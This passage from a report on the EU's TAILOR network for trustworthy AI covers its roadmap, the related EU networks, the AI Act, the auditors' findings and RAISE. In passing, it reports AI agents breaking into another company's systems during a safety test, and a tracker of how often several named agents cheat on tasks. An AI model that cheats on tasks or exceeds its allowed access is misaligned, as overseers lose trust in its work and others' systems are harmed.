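The draft ends its scientific part with a chapter on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. These models were less prominent when TAILOR was planned. The chapter raises concerns about bias, energy use, dependence on American companies, and languages that the models served badly. Multilingual models covered at most about 100 of the world's 7,000 or so languages. No single European university could usually afford to train a large model, so the chapter proposes pooling expertise and computers across Europe.

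None of this reached the recommendations, which mention neither foundation models nor language models:

| Area | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Methods for measuring how trustworthy a system is | Tools that continuously audit a system and correct problems |
| Science | Formal languages that people can read; model-based and data-driven methods combined for autonomous action; better benchmarks and tools for AutoAI | Adjustable autonomy; agents that model beliefs, goals and emotions; safe AutoAI for organisations with few experts |
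| Innovation | Reusable hybrid systems, with benchmarks; explanations suited to different users | "Trust by design", with verification against legal, social and technical criteria |

The omission soon looked serious because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months after Linköping's announcement, and language models became the AI systems that most people used. The recommendations on measurement and auditing also apply to language models, but a funder who read only the recommendations would not have learned that these models needed special attention.

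Adjustable autonomy has aged much better. In its simple form, an agent asks for help when it cannot do something, as when a robot cannot press a lift button. In 2022 the roadmap set a long-term goal of agents that also ask when they can act but the action seems questionable or unethical. That goal had become urgent by September 2026, when Heintz commented on AI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. The hard part is still getting agents to judge which actions are questionable, since they will not ask about an action if they see nothing wrong with it.

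### Is integration the only way?

TAILOR's founding claim was that trustworthy AI is impossible without integrating learning, optimisation and reasoning. Part of the argument was about what AI systems were able to do. The chapter on foundation models said that language models lacked integration with formal knowledge, which prevented them from logical reasoning "or even very simple deductions". Heintz was still making a similar point in April 2024, when he said on a slide that people could not trust ChatGPT, partly because it "cannot count or draw logical conclusions", although he also called it useful.

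That part of the argument has failed, because AI systems can now do far more than simple deductions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which almost certainly means that no fast program can do it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

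But the Unique Games proof also gives TAILOR's thesis some support. OpenAI released it with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. A learned system supplies the ideas and a reasoning system verifies them, so a mathematician can rely on the result without trusting the AI that found it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but that is much easier than checking the whole proof. This is a good example of integration producing trust, though it does not show that the AI needed Lean to find the proof, since a formal check can come afterwards.

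How much of the claim holds depends on what counts as integration. KU Leuven's project page defines optimisation broadly enough to include continuous optimisation, the kind that adjusts a neural network during training, so on that definition every neural network combines learning with optimisation. If the steps a language model writes out before its answer also count as reasoning, language models integrate learning, optimisation and reasoning, and the claim rules out very little. If reasoning has to use explicit rules and facts, as the partners usually meant, the claim is more interesting, but the mathematical results count against its premise about ability.

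The partners were right that a capable system can still be untrustworthy. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security startup Gray Swan (December 2026) tested how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

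These results don't show that explicit reasoning would solve the problem. An optimiser can also exploit a badly stated goal. Lean works so well because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for an honest summary or a fair interview. All the systems in the tracker are built around large language models, yet the worst rate is nearly eighty times the best, so differences within this approach evidently matter a great deal. Still, a low rate in 25 scenarios doesn't prove that a system will behave well everywhere.

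"The only way" is therefore too strong for the evidence. A more defensible claim is that explicit reasoning can make AI more trustworthy where people can state precisely what a correct answer is. To test whether it is necessary, researchers would have to compare hybrid systems with purely learned ones on the same tasks and count how often each cheats, makes mistakes or treats people unfairly. The roadmap's short-term recommendations include benchmarks for hybrid systems, but these would have to test purely learned systems too.

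## Ties to the other EU networks and to EU AI policy

### The other networks and VISION

The EU funded three other networks of excellence under the same call as TAILOR. AI4Media developed AI for news, film, games and other media, and studied how such systems affect society and democracy. ELISE worked on machine learning with the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), an association of researchers in the field. HumanE-AI-Net brought AI researchers together with cognitive and social scientists to build systems that can work with people and, in its applicants' word, "understand" them (CORDIS, *Making artificial intelligence human-centric*).

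These subjects overlapped with TAILOR's. AI4Media's partners also worked on robustness, fairness, explainability and privacy, according to their final report on CORDIS, *A European Excellence Centre for Media, Society and Democracy*. ELISE's partners wrote in *European Learning and Intelligent Systems Excellence*, also on CORDIS, that they studied "ethical, trustworthy and robust AI". Without coordination, the four networks could easily have reproduced the fragmentation they were supposed to reduce.

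VISION's job was to prevent that. It had nine partners and about 2 million euros from the EU, according to *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation*, the project page of CIIRC CTU, a partner in Prague. The EU funding was about 4% of the call's total budget. Because each network had its own grant, VISION could organise and persuade the networks but had little power to direct them. It brought their coordinators together every quarter and their project managers every month, and ran working groups on industry and other shared concerns.

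After a review three years into the project, VISION's team focused on a common visual identity for the networks, the joint agenda, and an interactive map of who in Europe works on which AI topics. The map was still a "first prototype" in the team's final report, *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation* (CORDIS), which covers the year to August 2024. It would have been much more useful in 2020 to researchers looking for partners in other countries.

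HumanE-AI-Net got its own partners to collaborate by dividing research into "micro projects", and most partners took part. Nearly 70 of these projects had led to 82 publications, according to the network's progress report on CORDIS. TAILOR's Connectivity Fund, by contrast, mainly supported ties with outside laboratories.

### Joint workshops and the doctoral academy

The networks' first joint activity was a series of Theme Development Workshops, which CLAIRE announced on 15 December 2020. The idea came from an earlier workshop CLAIRE held with the European Space Agency, according to CLAIRE's *Announcement of a series of Joint Theme Development Workshops*.

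Neither AI4Media nor ELISE helped to run the first three workshops. In May 2022, TAILOR, VISION and CLAIRE ran one on manufacturing, and AI4Media and HumanE-AI-Net joined them for another on bias and disinformation, as CLAIRE announced. ELISE, the only network that CLAIRE members did not coordinate, helped to run neither, so the workshops seem to have followed an existing division between CLAIRE and ELLIS.

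All four networks and VISION founded the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA), which shares courses and teaching materials among its members. By August 2024 it had 80 members, 160 lecturers, 82 courses and 243 students, according to AI4Media's final report. That is about three students per member and fewer than two per lecturer, so the academy had few students for the amount of teaching it offered. AI4Media also launched a programme that paid for 88 exchanges for junior researchers.

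ELISE's doctoral and postdoctoral programme with ELLIS was apparently the most successful training scheme among the four networks, although they did not run it together. It recruited 434 people, more than twice its target of 200, from more than 8,000 applicants. These numbers are not directly comparable with the academy's, since ELLIS selected researchers for supervised positions while the academy mainly offered courses.

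### The joint agenda

By 2023 each of the four networks had its own research agenda (TAILOR's was the roadmap), and the joint Strategic Research Agenda was meant to complement them. According to VISION's final report, TAILOR and ELISE led the joint agenda, so the CLAIRE and ELLIS sides did work closely together on this project.

The original four networks and two newer ones, ELSA and euROBIN, wrote the first version of the joint research agenda, according to AI-on-Demand Platform's *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)* (2023). They launched it with the European Commission in Brussels on 4 July 2023.

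The 2024 version of the joint agenda has nine research challenges. They include using AI and robotics to speed up research and innovation, and laying the technical groundwork for trustworthy AI, according to the European Commission's programme page, *Networks of Excellence*. The Commission also describes a new priority, which is to build safe and reliable foundation models, study their effect on AI research, and ensure they comply with regulation. The agenda thus closed the gap in TAILOR's 2022 recommendations, though more than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

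### The later networks

Five more networks followed under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme from 2021 to 2027:

- ELSA works on safe and secure AI and builds on ELLIS, according to CISPA's *ELSA publishes strategic research agenda*, an announcement by the German research centre that coordinates it.
- euROBIN works on robotics.
- ELIAS works on responsible and sustainable AI, with the planet, society and the individual as separate themes in ELIAS's *Strategic Research Agenda (SRA) on Pathways to Responsible and Sustainable AI* (2025).
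- dAIEDGE, which DFKI's *dAIEDGE* describes, works on AI "at the edge", meaning AI that runs on or near the device that collects the data, such as a camera, instead of in a distant data centre.
- ENFIELD works on trustworthy and energy-efficient AI.

The robotics network runs an unusual competition in which teams share their software modules in a common repository. Each team earns credit for its own robot's performance and for the performance of other teams that reuse its modules. This gives teams an incentive to help their rivals, which counting publications does not.

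The Commission required later networks to build on the first ones. Its 2021 call for a network on safe and secure AI, CORDIS's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, required applicants to "integrate with and complement" the ICT-48 projects and set aside tasks for doing so. A second call with the same main title, CORDIS's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres* (2022), repeated this requirement and also required applicants to show how they would extend the earlier networks' coverage. It gave "reasoning and learning" as an example of complementary perspectives that a network could combine. This was TAILOR's theme, but the idea predates the project, and the Commission did not credit TAILOR with it in the call.

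These additions brought the number of networks to nine, in which the Commission had invested more than 100 million euros. They included over 1,000 researchers and 100 industry organisations. The Commission credits the first generation with close to 4,000 publications. It repeatedly described European AI research as fragmented and responded each time with another network, which increased the amount of coordination needed.

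### From TAILOR to EU funding

TAILOR's best-documented channel for influencing EU decisions is the AI, Data and Robotics partnership between the Commission and Adra, an association of companies, universities and research organisations. Adra publishes an agenda recommending what the EU's research programmes should fund.

TAILOR co-led the joint agenda, and ELISE's partners reported that Adra used it as input when updating its own agenda. The Commission likewise calls the joint agenda "a significant contribution". The dates are consistent with this, since the joint agenda appeared in July 2023 and the new edition of Adra's agenda is dated February 2024. Adra's agenda also affects funding. In the 2022 call for networks, the Commission told applicants to cover research prioritised in the latest edition. That edition was from 2020, however, so the call shows that Adra's agenda can influence funding,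 but not that any of TAILOR's ideas did so through it.

The personal links are stronger. Heintz is the first of three editors of the February 2024 edition of the *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2024) and of its update (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2026). Marc Schoenauer, a main author of TAILOR's roadmap, contributed to the update. The other main author, Michela Milano, had co-edited the 2020 edition, which came out the month TAILOR began. Some of TAILOR's leaders were therefore helping to advise the Commission before the project could have given them that role.

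In the acknowledgements of the 2026 edition, the editors thank Adra's members, the Commission and five founding associations, including CLAIRE and ELLIS, but don't name any of the networks of excellence. The evidence that people from TAILOR had influence is much stronger than the evidence that its roadmap did.

It is also hard to tell how far the Commission follows Adra's advice. In the 2026 edition of the agenda, Heintz and colleagues wrote that the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 was in "full alignment" with their recommendations. But they updated the agenda after the plan came out, and they present their priorities partly as contributions to the plan. The alignment could mean that the Commission listened to Adra, that Adra adapted to the Commission, or both.

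### Heintz on lawmaking and the AI Act

Heintz wanted the roadmap to guide political decision-makers as well as research funding, and Linköping University presented it as a first step towards standards. Interviewed for *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI* (Törneholm, 2022), he objected that legal specialists without expert knowledge of AI write many of the legal proposals on it in the EU and its member states. He said that "legislation and standards must be based on knowledge" and that researchers could supply it by explaining what the latest methods can do.

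The argument is most convincing for standards. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but an inspector also needs a test and a pass mark. If lawyers set the pass mark without technical advice, they may choose one that no system can reach, or one that a dangerous system passes easily. The argument is weaker for the law's basic aims, since expertise in AI does not settle what is just. The Commission had already involved technical experts by appointing Heintz and other AI researchers to its High-Level Expert Group in 2018.

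TAILOR released the roadmap in 2022, too late to shape the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act, so the roadmap could have affected the final text, but there is no clear evidence that it did. Heintz's membership of the expert group and his appointment to the Act's Scientific Panel in 2026 are more direct links to EU AI policy, though neither was a TAILOR activity.

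The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

### What the EU's auditors found

Most of the figures on the networks' achievements come from the networks themselves or from the Commission, which funded the networks. The closest thing to an outside evaluation is a May 2024 report by the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money. The report covers the Commission's AI plans and investments as a whole rather than TAILOR in particular, but several of its criticisms concern problems that the networks were supposed to solve.

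The auditors concluded that the EU had so far had little success in developing Europe's AI ecosystem. They found no EU body that coordinated AI projects at the planning, implementation or evaluation stage. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), their examples included three uncoordinated EU-funded projects to classify the field of AI. VISION's team also developed a classification for its map, which may have been a fourth.

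They also criticised the Commission for not checking after projects ended whether anyone had put the results to commercial use. One cybersecurity project expanded its commercialisation plan from 8 pages to 117 but commercialised nothing. AI projects in Horizon 2020 led to 0.65 patent applications per 10 million euros, against 0.87 for the programme as a whole. At that rate, a grant the size of TAILOR's would produce less than one application. Patents are a poor measure of a basic research network, whose results mostly appear in articles and free software, but the lack of later checks matters for TAILOR too, because four years of funding should have effects that appear only after the final report.

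In its official reply to the auditors, the European Commission (2024) argued that an AI ecosystem takes time to build and that many of its measures had only just started. It promised to collect data on the use of results after Horizon Europe projects end, which it had not done under Horizon 2020. But it rejected the auditors' requests for performance targets specific to AI and for a better system to track AI funding, which it considered too expensive and burdensome.

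The figures for 2021 and 2022 suggest that better tracking would help. The auditors found that the EU spent about 1.4 billion euros on AI in those years, 600 million short of a 2 billion target. The Commission reported more than 3 billion for the same period. Part of the difference may be that the Commission counted money on offer in calls for proposals under two programmes, but a gap this large makes it hard to know what Europe spent. In November 2024, the Council of the EU announced in *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) that the member states agreed with the auditors on the need to invest more.

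### Several networks or one large centre?

Some people think Europe should concentrate its money in one large AI centre modelled on CERN. Physicists from many countries share CERN's accelerator because none of their universities could build one alone, and the cost of training the largest AI models creates a similar problem. The Commission accepted part of this argument in its reply to the auditors, writing that size was becoming more important in computing power, data and capital. TAILOR's grant, spread over its partners, could not have paid for training a large model.

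The supporters of networks answer that Europe's strength is spread across many places. ELISE's partners wanted excellent laboratories to act as "local anchors" across the continent and keep young researchers in Europe. In the 2022 call, the Commission wrote that Europe's diversity could lead to "healthy competition, rather than the fragmentation of the AI community". ELISE's recruitment supports the claim that researchers are spread across Europe, since its 434 recruits had supervisors at 132 institutions and companies in 17 countries. Its computing record is more modest, consisting of a storage cluster in Linz with a small "showcase" set of AI processors.

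In 2018, CLAIRE asked for both a network of centres across Europe and a central facility with CERN-like infrastructure. The two ideas are compatible, but the EU later funded the networks and not the central facility.

The Commission's newest answer is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, launched in November 2025. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes it as a virtual institute and a planned "CERN for AI". The comparison is generous, because CERN has a main site with its own machine, while the members of a virtual institute stay where they are. The larger change is in access to computers. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, 600 million euros will buy researchers time on AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. Networks of excellence and doctoral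 networks get 75 million in the pilot, an eighth as much. It is sensible to concentrate the machines and leave the researchers spread out if the gigafactories are ready in time.

RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, when the Commission was looking for members for its academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). On 15 October the Commission announced the first pledges from Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and others. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported that such pledges can include access to AI models, computing capacity, data or training.

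The part of RAISE closest to TAILOR is a 17 million euro pilot for fundamental AI research. It is for institutes with their own legal structure, dedicated facilities and many AI research teams. They are to work together as a distributed "European AI Institute" and jointly supervise doctoral students. Ideal-ist's *Apply AI* reports that four consortia applied and the Commission selected one, and estimates that the grant agreement will be signed in mid-December 2026. The selected consortium will have to cooperate with the existing networks of excellence and write another strategic research agenda, with the explicit targets and milestones that the first version of TAILOR's roadmap lacked.
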